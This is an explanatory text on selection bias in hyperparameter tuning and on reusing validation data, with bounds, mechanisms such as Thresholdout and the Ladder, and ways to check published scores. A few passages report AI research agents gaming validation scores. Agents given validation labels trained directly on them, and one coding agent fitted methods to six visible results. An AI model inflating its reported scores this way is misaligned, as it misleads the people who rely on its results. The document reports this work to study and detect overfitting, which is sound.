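Some methods keep the advantage of conditional intervals for clear winners but avoid the extreme widths. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid method by the economist Isaiah Andrews and colleagues, which combines a conditional interval with a simultaneous one. The hospital could use 0.5 percentage points of its 5% error rate for a simultaneous bound and the rest for a conditional bound that can't fall below it. For the typical winner among 50, the simultaneous bound would be 75.9%. A near tie would then lower the hospital's bound by about 10 points instead of 24 or 48. Unlike a conditional interval, the hybrid interval doesn't guarantee 95% coverage for each possible winner. In the simulations by Berman and colleagues, the hybrid intervals were stable but wider than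 necessary.

The guarantee for each possible winner still holds if the hospital adds noise to its choice. If the hospital always picks the highest score, the selection uses up most of the information in a narrow winner's score. If chance also influences the choice, a narrow winner might have lost and a close loser might have won, so winning reveals less about how lucky the score was.

*Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error* (Guan, 2018), the oldest version of this idea covered here, makes two noisy copies of the validation errors. It adds a small multiple of random noise to the copy used for choosing the model and subtracts a large multiple of the same noise from the copy used for estimating its error. With the right multiples, the two copies are independent, so luck in the first doesn't bias the second. At the default setting, the second copy has about 11 times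 the variance of the original errors, so Guan averages the results over 100 draws of the noise. The calculation needs only the matrix of validation losses. In simulations with 100 cases and random labels, the winner's cross-validated error was about 45%, and the corrected estimate was 49.4%, close to the true 50%.

Guan also built 90% intervals by resampling the losses and adding a margin of 1/(√n × ln n) at each end, which is 2.2 points for 100 cases. These intervals covered the true error between 87% and 97% of the time across the simulations. They estimate the average error of the models that the noisy rule picks, so the guarantee does not apply to each selected model separately.

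Bakshi and colleagues do provide that guarantee. They pick configuration j with a probability proportional to

exp(score of j / (τ × s))

where s is the standard deviation of all the scores and τ controls the amount of noise. Setting τ to q / ln m for m configurations guarantees that the chosen score is, on average, at most q standard deviations below the highest one. Suppose the hospital's 50 scores have a standard deviation of 2.83 points and it sets q to 0.5. A configuration one patient behind the leader is then a quarter as likely to win as the leader, one that is two patients behind is 6% as likely, and one that is four patients behind has almost no chance. The average loss is at most 1.4 points of validation score. Much of that would have been luck, so the loss in true accuracy should be smaller.

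The hospital knows the exact probability of choosing each configuration, so it can calculate how selection changes the distribution of the chosen configuration's score. It multiplies the normal density at each score by the probability that the configuration would have been chosen with that score. The interval contains the true values for which the observed score is plausible under the resulting distribution.

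In a simulated example, the standard conditional method gave intervals 5.96 times as long as those from this method. The new intervals were also shorter than those from the adaptive simultaneous method of Zrnic and Fithian. Choosing on half the data and testing on the other half gave intervals closer in length to the new ones, but it picked noticeably worse options. The theory covers scores that are only approximately normal. Bakshi and colleagues applied the method to clinical trials, rankings from pairwise comparisons and measures of feature importance, but did not test it on a hyperparameter search.

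The hospital must decide to use the noisy rule before it picks its model, because it can't apply the method after taking the highest score. The noise could also lead two analysts with identical data to choose different models.

### A comparison on tuned models

Paraschakis and colleagues compared BBC-CV and BBC-F, the two bootstrap corrections that resample stored predictions, with other methods for lower-bounding the winner's AUC. They tested nine methods and variants, including Rink and Brannath's, plus a naive bootstrap that resamples the winner's predictions as if the winner had been the only configuration tried.

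The experiments on real data used 11 datasets, with 100 repetitions per dataset. Each repetition drew 50 or 500 cases, ran ten-fold cross-validation over a fixed grid of 766 configurations, and measured the best-scoring configuration's AUC on the remaining cases. The simulations generated predictions for 100 or 500 configurations, with 200 repetitions per setting. The table gives the lowest and highest coverage across datasets or settings for bounds meant to hold 95% of the time.

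| Method | Real data, 50 cases | Real data, 500 cases | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive bootstrap | 28–44% | 59–90% | 42–79% |
| Rink and Brannath | 19–94% | 91–100% | 81–98% |
| BBC-CV | 93–97% | 92–100% | 97–100% |
| BBC-F | 90–95% | 93–99% | 92–100% |

On the real data, the naive bootstrap's confidence interval contained the true AUC in 28% to 90% of runs, depending on the dataset, and BBC-CV's interval did so in 92% to 100%. With only 100 runs per dataset, a measured coverage of 92% is compatible with a true coverage of 95%. The other methods, mostly standard formulas for the uncertainty of an AUC, often had coverage below 95%. On one dataset with 50 cases, only the two BBC methods produced a result. For the simulated data, the naive bootstrap and the method by Rink and Brannath have results only for 500 cases.

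A lower bound with good coverage can still be too far below the true performance to be informative. With 50 cases, the BBC-CV bound was 0.13 to 0.24 below the true AUC on four of the five datasets, so a model with a true AUC of 0.80 might have a lower bound of 0.60. With 500 cases, the bound was 0.02 to 0.06 below the true AUC.

BBC's developers ran this comparison, and its design suits their method in several ways. Their method uses every cross-validated prediction, whereas Rink and Brannath's method had to divide the same cases into a part for choosing finalists and a part for evaluating them. With 50 cases, neither part is large enough, so the 19% is weak evidence of how Rink and Brannath's method would perform with the separate test set it was designed for. The bounds are also one-sided, which favors methods that err on the low side, as BBC-CV tends to do. In addition, all the searches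 were static.

BBC-CV also does not correct for the dependence between folds, because it resamples patients as if their losses were independent. Its intervals are too wide by a factor of about 1.3, which probably hides the problem. This extra width may not be enough where the dependence is strong, as in the simulation by Bates and colleagues, where intervals had to be widened by a factor of 1.6 even before any selection.

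## Limiting what a long search learns from its validation data

When a person or an AI agent tries hundreds of ideas and reads each score before choosing the next, there is no fixed list of configurations to correct for, and the search usually can't be repeated on fresh folds. The hospital can still limit how much the feedback on each attempt reveals about the validation patients. If the feedback carries little information, the search could have ended in only a limited number of ways, and a bound that covers all of them also covers the actual outcome.

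These bounds require thousands of validation cases, so suppose the hospital pools its records with a regional network and now has 5,000 validation patients.

### The bound for a fixed list

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average can stray from its expected value. For one model, chosen without the validation data and scored on n patients with losses between 0 and 1, it gives

probability that the validation error is off by more than ε ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

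If the right-hand side is 5% and n = 5,000, then ε = 1.9 points. The ordinary interval for a model with 80% accuracy would extend only 1.1 points. It is narrower because it uses the model's accuracy and a normal approximation, whereas Hoeffding's inequality holds for any accuracy and any sample size.

For k models fixed in advance, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the k separate chances. This step is the union bound, and the Bonferroni correction rests on it too. If δ is the error rate the hospital will accept, the margin becomes

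ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

For 1,000 models and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(10.6/10,000), or 3.3 points. With probability at least 95%, all 1,000 scores, including the best one, are within 3.3 points of the models' true performance. For a million models, the margin is only 4.2 points.

### Counting what an adaptive search could have tried

When a search uses earlier results to choose later models, the count must include every model it could have tried, as in the two-stage search. Suppose the only feedback after each trial is a yes or a no, such as whether the model beat the best one so far. If everything that doesn't come from the validation patients is fixed, such as the training data, the random seeds and the analyst's way of reacting to each answer, then the first model is fixed too. There are two possible second models, one for each answer, and four possible third models. Over k trials, that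 makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ − 1 possible models.

Nobody has to write this list down. It only has to exist independently of the validation patients, and then the union bound applies with 2ᵏ in place of k:

ε = √((k × ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

With 1,000 trials and 5,000 patients, the margin is 26.4 points, compared with 3.3 for the fixed list. Dwork and colleagues state more generally that if an analyst's earlier results fit into k bits, the analyst could have seen at most 2ᵏ different sets of results, so the chance of a misleading result grows at most 2ᵏ-fold.

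The larger margin guards against bias that can actually occur. The majority vote of random guessers described earlier needs only one yes-or-no answer per guesser, and with 1,000 answers about 5,000 coin-flip labels it would score about 14 points too high. Exact scores carry far more information than yes-or-no answers, because an accuracy on 5,000 patients can take 5,001 values. Applying the same count to 1,000 trials with exact scores gives a margin of 92 points, which is useless.

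### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a mechanism called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the validation data. The analyst can use the training data freely. The hospital sets a threshold, such as one point, and a budget B, and the mechanism handles each model as follows:

1. Compute the model's accuracy on the training data and on the validation data.
2. If the two differ by less than the threshold plus some random noise, report the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
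3. Otherwise, report the validation accuracy with random noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
4. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

The noise makes the mechanism differentially private, which means that replacing any one validation patient barely changes the probability of any reply. The search would have received almost the same replies without any one patient, so it can't adapt to the quirks of individual patients. The number of models the mechanism can check grows exponentially with the number of validation patients, as long as few of the models overfit.

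The budget is expensive, however. One of the paper's sufficient conditions is

n ≥ 2B / (σ × τ)

where τ is the error the hospital will tolerate and σ is the scale of the noise in the reported accuracy. For a tolerance of 5 points and noise of about 1 point, each unit of budget costs 4,000 validation cases, so the hospital's 5,000 would pay for a single overfitted model.

Hyperparameter search would use up that budget at once. Boosted trees often classify nearly every training patient correctly, so their training accuracy is far above their validation accuracy and every trial triggers step 3. The theory also holds if a different dataset replaces the training data, so the hospital could tune freely on half of its validation patients and access the other half only through the mechanism. But 2,500 patients are too few to meet the condition above.

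Their other mechanism, SparseValidate, answers yes-or-no questions about the validation data, such as whether a model is at least 85% accurate. Its guarantee comes from counting the possible sequences of answers, which are few if nearly all the answers are the same.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, applied the same counting to machine-learning competitions. On platforms such as Kaggle, participants submit predictions again and again and see their scores on a public leaderboard, which tempts them to adjust their models to its test cases. Blum and Hardt observed that a leaderboard needs to report only the best result so far. Their mechanism has one setting, the step size η:

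1. Compute the new model's validation error.
2. If it is more than η below the last reported error, report it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, repeat the last reported error.

With a step of one point, five trials might go like this:

| Trial | Validation error | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2% | 20% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 20% |
| 3 | 18.7% | 19% |
| 4 | 18.2% | 19% |
| 5 | 17.6% | 18% |

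The analyst can't tell that the second model scored better than the first, or the fourth better than the third, so small lucky gains don't influence the next choice.

The reported error can fall only about 1/η times before it reaches zero. To reconstruct all the replies, it is enough to know the trials at which the reported error changed and the new values. A transcript, meaning the full sequence of replies, therefore has a description of at most (1/η + 2) × log₂(4k/η) bits. The number of trials now enters only through its logarithm. A smaller step gives more precise replies but allows more transcripts, and at the best compromise the worst-case error is proportional to

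(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than √(log k / n), even if the analyst fixes all the models in advance.

This guarantee is weak at the hospital's sample size. With 5,000 patients and 1,000 trials, the best step is about 7 points and the total margin is about 20, not much better than the 26 points for unrestricted yes-or-no answers. A 7-point step would also hide most of the gains from tuning. The Ladder's advantage appears in very long searches. After a million trials, its margin is still only about 24 points, while the other bound has long exceeded 100.

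The mechanism did better in practice than this calculation suggests. Blum and Hardt tested a version that needs no step size and reports a score only when it is a statistically significant improvement on the participant's previous best. Under a deliberate attack on the leaderboard, this version's bias stayed small, while Kaggle's method quickly became inaccurate as submissions accumulated. On real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder's leaderboard and Kaggle's did not differ significantly. That competition had little overfitting, so this test shows that the Ladder did no harm but not that it was needed.

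The Ladder guarantees an accurate estimate of only the lowest error so far, not of every model's error. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method that must answer every question can stay accurate on more than about n² questions that an adversary chooses adaptively, where n is the number of validation cases. For 5,000 cases, that is about 25 million questions. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) lists hyperparameter tuning and early stopping among the tasks that need only the best result.

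*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases needed grows with the cube of the desired precision, so halving the error takes eight times as many cases, compared with four for a fixed list. The requirement also grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The same should apply to a hospital where several analysts each get their own replies and share what they learn. Hardt reduced the error from the order of n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4) by adding randomness to the Ladder, so halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many cases instead of eight.

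### One bit per trial

Bertran, Aaron Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduce the feedback further. Their version has no step size and reports no scores. The hospital would run it like this:

1. Before the search, fix the maximum number of trials and the maximum number of improvements, say 50 and seven.
2. After each trial, compare the new model's validation score with the best so far and reply "improved" or "not improved".
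3. Stop when either limit is reached.
4. Reveal the scores only after the search has ended.

The first model always counts as an improvement because there is no earlier score to beat. The second improvement can come at any of the 49 later trials, so 49 transcripts lead to it. In general, the number of transcripts that lead to the j-th improvement is the number of ways to choose j − 1 of those 49 trials. Bertran and colleagues give each of the seven possible improvements a seventh of the 5% error rate and apply the union bound over the transcripts that lead to it. With 5,000 validation cases, the margins are as follows.

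| Improvement | Possible transcripts | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

With probability at least 95%, all the intervals contain their true values at once, whatever the analyst did in response to the replies. If the seventh improvement scored 84%, the hospital could state that the model's true accuracy is at least 79.3%. For accuracy, a sharper inequality that uses the score itself raises this lower limit to about 80.4%.

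The cap on improvements matters more as the search gets longer. The table compares the margins for 5,000 cases under the three kinds of search.

| Trials | Fixed list | Yes-or-no replies, no cap | Yes-or-no replies, at most seven improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.8 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | over 100 | 8.3 |

Seven improvements is a low cap for a long search. If all configurations were equally good and their errors independent, the t-th trial would be the best so far with probability 1/t, so luck alone would produce about 4.5 improvements in 50 trials and 7.5 in 1,000. A long search that makes real progress needs a higher cap, but allowing 20 improvements in 1,000 trials raises the margin to 9.9 points.

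The guarantee holds only if the hospital sets both limits before the search and the analyst has no other access to the validation patients. It would fail if the hospital looked at the transcript and then picked the limits that gave the narrowest interval. With the original 200 validation patients, the margin at the seventh improvement would be 23.5 points, so a small hospital is better off with a test set or nested cross-validation.

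### Why reused benchmarks held up

Researchers have tuned models on the same public benchmarks for years and seen exact scores each time, so the worst-case theory would allow severe overfitting. Bertran and colleagues describe two studies from 2019 that found much less. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Models scored noticeably lower on the new images, but gains on the old test sets mostly carried over to the new ones. This suggests that the new images were harder and that the progress was real. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

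Reuse does so little damage partly because the test set is large. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the standard error is 0.3 points for models with 90% accuracy. Choosing the best of 1,000 equally good models with independent errors would inflate the score by about one point. Real models also make many of the same mistakes, which Mania and colleagues (2019) propose as another reason. As described earlier, correlated errors reduce selection bias.

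Other explanations concern the task and the analysts. Feldman and colleagues argue that having many classes makes a test set harder to exploit. Zrnic and Hardt (2019) model analysts who react mostly to recent results or stay close to their first ideas, and who therefore exploit the test set much less than the adversary in the worst-case proofs. Arora and Zhang (2021) argue that although a successful model may be the outcome of hundreds of experiments, another expert could often rebuild it from a few choices, such as the architecture, the optimiser and the training schedule. By the counting argument, a model with such a short description length can't contain much information specific to the test set.

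### AI agents with hidden validation data

That last explanation is hard to test on human researchers, because they can't forget what they have seen. Bertran and colleagues tested it with AI research agents. Each agent, an instance of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus, edited a training script, trained a model, asked for feedback and decided what to try next. The eight tasks covered census data, simulated gene measurements, film reviews, two image-classification benchmarks, image generation, text prediction and a model of human preferences. The agents could not open the validation sets, which ranged from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, except for text prediction, which used 5 million tokens (words or fragments of words).

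Bertran and colleagues ran agents for up to several hundred iterations with exact scores as feedback. Validation performance stayed close to performance on a separate holdout set in all eight tasks. When the researchers replaced the scores with one-bit replies, the final models did as well or slightly better on the holdout set in every task. On the five classification tasks, validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, within the calculated intervals.

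The agents therefore did no worse without seeing the exact scores. Bertran and colleagues suggest that an agent mostly chooses between quite different strategies, whose effects are large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer. This may not hold in the last stage of tuning, where an analyst compares nearly identical settings and differences of a tenth of a point matter.

In the other half of the study, a language model condensed each successful strategy into at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent received only this summary and the training data, and tried to reproduce the result. It succeeded at 38 of the 41 points where the original agent had improved its best score. A summary of one text-prediction model listed its layers, width, optimiser and batch size in shorthand. Performance held up even when that summary was cut to 16 tokens. With an empty summary, the fresh agents only matched the original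 agents' first model, so the summaries did contain the useful information.

However, the test for success was too lenient to detect a selection bias of one or two points, which is typical of the searches described earlier. A reproduction passed if the original score was no more than 5% higher in relative terms, so a model with 94% accuracy passed if its copy reached 89.5%. The formal bound for these summaries is also loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation cases, a 32-token summary has a margin of about 20 points, and the bound applies to the copy, not to the original model.

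The test detects gross overfitting. Bertran and colleagues told agents to maximise validation performance above all else and gave them the validation examples and labels. For several tasks they also shrank the validation set, in one case to 200 images, or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, and the agents had usually trained directly on the validation examples. Fresh agents with a 128-token summary and no validation data could not reproduce these gains, and their results followed the holdout performance. Flagging checkpoints whose results could not be reproduced identified all 38 overfitted ones and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. This success rate may not apply to subtler overfitting, such as picking a lucky configuration.

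### An agent with six visible validation units

A smaller search with a coding agent ended very differently. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) study AI systems that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Testing these systems is expensive, so they asked a coding agent to find a way to pick 32 of 107 test tasks and predict a system's score on the full set from those 32. The agent had the results of six systems. A script fitted each proposed method to five systems and measured its error on the sixth, leaving out each system in turn, then reported the average error to the agent.

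As the agent tried 34 methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 to 0.01 percentage points. On a seventh system, whose results the agent never saw, the error went from 3.90 to 4.00. One system is a very noisy test, so the slight rise is not meaningful, but a real improvement as large as the one in validation should have been visible.

The search was much shorter than those of Bertran and colleagues, so the difference can be explained by the number of validation units but not by the number of trials. The data contain thousands of task scores, but only six cases for testing how well a method predicts the score of a new system. Even if those six were independent, Hoeffding's margin for a single method fixed in advance would be 55% of the full range of the error.

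The agent could also see the six systems' results. There are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 tasks from 107, and many of them will match six known averages almost exactly. An agent that can read the averages can write a method that fits them, even unintentionally. One-bit feedback would not have helped, because the agent could have computed the validation error itself. The transcript bound holds only if the search learns about the validation data solely through the replies.

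Many practical searches also learn from the validation data through error analysis, without anyone noticing. Kim and Park (2026), in *MAGNET*, describe an automated search at their company that tried about 5,000 configurations of a video-safety classifier and scored them all on the same 592 videos. Each round started with an analysis of the previous winner's mistakes on those videos, which reveals much more than a score. The winner reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 98.5%, with a bootstrap interval from 97.7% to 99.4%. Kim and Park warn that reusing an evaluation set this way risks adaptive overfitting, and they recommend a separate test set for the final report.

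Methods chosen by such searches can have mixed results on new data. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) had an agent look for better ways to combine professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. Three independent searches ran 661 experiments in total and scored each one on the same 65 forecast dates. On those dates, the three winners had errors 14%, 49% and 19% lower than a simple average of the forecasts. Shin then collected 36 later quarters and scored each winner on them once. The first two had errors 5.5% and 19% lower than the simple average, and the third had an error 9% higher. With so few quarters, neither gain was statistically significant.

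Retraining a search's winner with new random seeds is a weaker check than scoring it on new data. In *Auto-FL-Research*, Holger Roth, Xu and colleagues (2026) let agents try 100 candidates on each of 11 tasks in federated learning, where several institutions train a shared model without pooling their records. They then retrained each winner and its baseline with five random seeds. Nine of the 11 gains held up, and the other two had come from lucky training runs. But retraining leaves the evaluation cases unchanged, so it can't reveal whether a model just suits those particular cases. For two of the tasks, they also chose a winner on one part of the evaluation data and scored it on the rest. The gain on handwritten characters held up, at 3 points of accuracy, but the gain on heart disease did not, even though it had been a steady 7 points across the five seeds.

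## Reporting a tuned result and checking a reported one

The corrections above all require information about the search, such as how many configurations it tried and which patients it used to score them. A reader judging a published score has only what the authors chose to report.

### What the authors need to report

Suppose the hospital tunes nearest neighbours on 320 of its 400 patients and tests the best configuration on the other 80. It must report these items.

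| Item | The hospital's entry | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | 50 values of k, two measures of similarity, three ways to fill in missing values | It gives the number of possible configurations, here 300 |
| Trials | All 300, each scored once by five-fold cross-validation | It sets the likely size of the selection bias |
| Kind of search | Static: the list was fixed in advance | It shows whether 300 is the right count and which corrections apply |
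| Data that chose the winner | The 320 patients | Scores on these patients are validation scores |
| Data behind the published number | The 80 patients, set aside at random before any analysis | It shows whether the number is a validation or a test score |
| Interval | Ordinary 95% interval for 80 independent patients | It shows whether the interval needs to allow for selection |
| Looks at the test data | One, after freezing the model | After a second look and a change to the model, the 80 become validation patients |

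The hospital should also report which metric it used and when it chose that metric. Simon Roth found that changing the metric changed the ranking of models on 31% of datasets, so trying several metrics and reporting the most favorable one is another form of selection.

Authors often leave out the items that matter most here. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language processing conference against a similar list. It found that 92% described the data splits and 74% gave at least some of the winning hyperparameter values, but only 14% described the search method, 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the range of values searched. None reported everything on the list. The winning values help readers rebuild the model, but they don't show how much luck went into its score. Reporting may have improved since 2018.

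The number of trials should include informal ones, such as preprocessing options tried by hand, extra random seeds and abandoned versions. According to Sauer and colleagues, authors rarely report tuning any preprocessing step other than feature selection. Many also fail to describe the preprocessing, so others can't apply the published model correctly.

### Curves of the expected best score

Dodge and colleagues recommend reporting the curve mentioned earlier, which gives the expected best validation score for each number of trials, to show how much the result depended on the size of the search. They compared logistic regression with a neural network for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, using 50 random trials for each. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the network did for larger budgets. The two best scores alone would not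 have shown this.

An analyst can draw the curve from a single search. Suppose five random trials scored 74%, 76%, 77%, 79% and 82%. To estimate the expected best score of two trials, the analyst averages the higher score over all possible pairs. The original estimator draws the pairs with replacement, so the same trial can appear twice in a pair. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this makes the estimate too low on average and proposed drawing without replacement.

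| Trials | With replacement | Without replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| 4 | 80.5% | 81.4% |
| 5 | 80.9% | 82.0% |

Drawing without replacement is unbiased, but its last point is the best score observed, which varies a lot from one search to the next. Dodge and colleagues later compared the two methods and a third in simulations, and they still recommend the original estimator, which had the smallest average squared error. The unbiased estimator more often ranked two models wrongly.

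Either curve can mislead when it is based on few trials. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) drew two samples of 25 trials for the same pair of text classifiers and got different answers about whether one classifier ever overtook the other. The ordinary bootstrap doesn't capture this uncertainty well. In simulations by Tang and colleagues with 50 trials, its 95% intervals contained the true expected best score of 20 trials only about 70% of the time.

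Lourie and colleagues built confidence bands that have the right coverage for random search. They first bound F, the share of all configurations that score below a given value. The best of k trials falls below that value with probability Fᵏ, so a bound on F gives a bound on the curve of best score against number of trials. For example, 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5, so about half of all ten-trial searches end above the 93rd percentile of single-trial scores. With 48 trials, the fourth-highest score estimates that percentile. To compare two methods, they tentatively suggest calling the evidence weak if only one band excludes the other method's estimated curve, fair if each band excludes the other's curve, and strong if the bands don't overlap.

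The number of trials needed depends on whether the goal is to rank algorithms or to get close to their best scores. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) used 200 trials for each pair of algorithm and dataset. In tasks with continuous controls, most of the improvement came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. In tasks with discrete controls, the ranking settled within about 10 to 25 trials, but the scores kept rising. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) fits a formula to 48 trials to predict what a longer search would achieve.

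These methods assume that the trials are independent draws, as in random search. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), a comparison of two training algorithms, averages its curve over 10,000 random orderings of 23 configurations. The researchers had added some of those configurations after seeing earlier results, and they point out that the curve therefore describes the finished pool, not what a new adaptive search would achieve.

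None of this removes selection bias. Even Tang and colleagues' unbiased estimator describes validation scores, not true performance. In the film-review example, the best network scored 40.5% and the best logistic regression 39.8%. Each score came from 1,101 validation sentences, so its standard error was about 1.5 points, twice the gap between them. The network's scores also varied more across configurations, and a method with more variable scores gains more from a long search even if the extra variation is only noise. To show true performance, authors would have to plot the winner's score on untouched data for each search budget.

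### Checking a score of 78% on 120 patients

Readers usually have much less to go on. Suppose a study of 120 patients reports a cross-validated accuracy of 78% for the best of 300 configurations and has no test set. A reader can still do a rough check:

1. The standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 120), or 3.8 points. The naive 95% interval therefore runs from about 71% to 85%.
2. If all 300 configurations were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be 2.88 standard errors too high on average. That is 10.9 points, which would put the true accuracy at about 67%.
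3. The standard error is larger at 67% than at 78%. Allowing for this, 300 tied configurations would have to be about 66% accurate for the best to average 78%.

The true accuracy of this study's model is probably higher than that. The 300 models learned from the same patients and make many of the same mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.75, the bias would be 5.4 points instead of 10.9. Real differences between the configurations reduce it further. Each fold model also trained on fewer than 120 patients, which offsets a little of the bias. A reasonable guess for the true accuracy is the low to middle 70s, give or take several points.

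The reader can also compute a cautious lower bound. Spreading a 5% error rate over 300 configurations raises the one-sided multiplier from 1.645 to 3.59, so the bound is 78 − 3.59 × 3.8, or about 64%. Using the larger standard error lowers it to about 62%. Accounting for the dependence between folds would lower it a little more.

Both bounds may be useless for some outcomes. If 80 of the 120 patients had the same outcome, a model that always predicted it would be 67% accurate, and the study would provide only weak evidence that its own model had learned anything.

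The bias could exceed 11 points if the search used earlier scores to choose later configurations, as Bayesian optimisation does. The 11-point figure assumes 300 configurations, but such a search might have chosen its 300 from a million possible ones. The general limit on the bias is √(2 ln m) standard errors for m possible configurations, which is 12.8 points for 300 and 19.9 for a million. Bayesian optimisation probably stays far below the higher limit, since it added only about a point or less to the winner's gap in Schröder's experiments.

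### What to ask the authors for

The reader should first ask how many patients had each outcome, whether the 120 records come from 120 different people, and whether the 300 includes everything the authors tried. The authors could answer in a few minutes, and their answers might settle the matter.

A reader can next ask for the stored predictions, a table of 120 rows and 300 columns, and the true outcomes. With these, the reader can run the bootstrap correction in seconds and measure how strongly the models' errors are correlated. After a dynamic search, the bootstrap corrects only part of the bias. The table contains none of the patients' measurements, so the authors may be able to share it when they can't share the records.

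Authors who can't share anything can rerun the search on shuffled labels, as Boulesteix and Strobl suggested. They would do the following:

1. Shuffle the outcomes among the 120 patients, so that no measurement can predict them.
2. Rerun everything that used the outcomes, including feature selection and the full search, and record the best score.
3. Repeat this with new shuffles, say 99 times.
4. Count how many of the shuffled searches reached 78%, add one, and divide by 100.

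If none of the 99 shuffles scores as high as the real data, the p-value is 0.01. With five folds, each shuffle takes 1,500 training runs, so 99 shuffles take 148,500. Twenty shuffles take 30,000 and are enough to show the typical score from luck alone. If half the patients had each outcome, the best of 300 equally accurate, independent configurations would average about 63% on shuffled data. A real score of 78% would then be hard to explain by luck.

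The rerun also works for an automated dynamic search, because the search reacts to the shuffled scores as it did to the real ones. It can also reveal some mistakes in the workflow. If the authors selected features using all the labels before cross-validation, the shuffled searches might score 75% or more, which would almost never happen on 120 balanced cases without that mistake. But if one of the measurements is a stand-in for the outcome, such as a drug given only to patients who came back, shuffling breaks that link and the rerun doesn't reveal the problem. Duplicate patients also go undetected, because shuffling makes the labels of the two copies unrelated.

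The rerun tests whether the model is better than guessing, but it doesn't estimate the model's accuracy. A score far above those from shuffled data can still be several points too high.

### Mistakes that don't show in the paper

A reader who makes all these checks still relies on the authors' description of what they did. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reviews that had found data leakage, meaning that information from the evaluation data had reached the model or that the evaluation was otherwise not a fair test. They counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their running list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields when it was last updated in May 2024.

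The list reflects where people have looked for leakage more than how common it is. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 648 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan call the total a vast underestimate in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, because systematic checks in many fields find leakage in most of the studies sampled.

It also isn't a count of inflated tuned scores. Reporting the best validation score isn't listed as a separate error in any of the 41 reviews. The closest error, selecting features with the test data included, appears in nine of them. Most of the others involve missing test sets, preprocessing all the data at once, or related records on both sides of a split.

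In *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil war that had complete code and data available. Four contained errors, and these were the only four that claimed machine learning beat logistic regression. None of the errors could be detected from the papers' text alone. After correction, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression. Code is therefore worth requesting even when the methods section looks sound.

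### Publishing the best of 27 chatbots

The Chatbot Arena leaderboard left out the number of trials. Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous answers to their question, asks which is better, and turns the votes into a rating for each language model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested several private variants of a model on the site and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The leaderboard showed a single score with an ordinary confidence interval, as if the company had tested only one variant.

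To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, correctly objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two intervals overlap and that the difference is therefore ordinary noise. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points, so a 17-point gap between identical models is not unusual. But a company that publishes the higher of two such scores gains about 6 points on average from that noise.

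The two sides disagree much more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tests many variants. Their paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place but about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that these figures depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

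LMArena's figure is close to what the formula for selection bias gives. For evenly matched models, 3,000 votes produce a standard error of roughly 6 rating points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. With 27 variants, the bias would be about 13 points, or about 21 using the larger standard error of the two identical copies. The simulated gains are larger partly because the variants differed in actual quality. Choosing a better variant isn't inflation if the company releases the variant it tested.

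Unlike a fixed validation set, the leaderboard keeps collecting votes after the choice. A rating from those new votes alone would have no selection bias, just like a score on an untouched test set. If the old votes still count towards the rating, the bias shrinks only gradually. With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, 60% of the bias remains, so 11 points become about 7.

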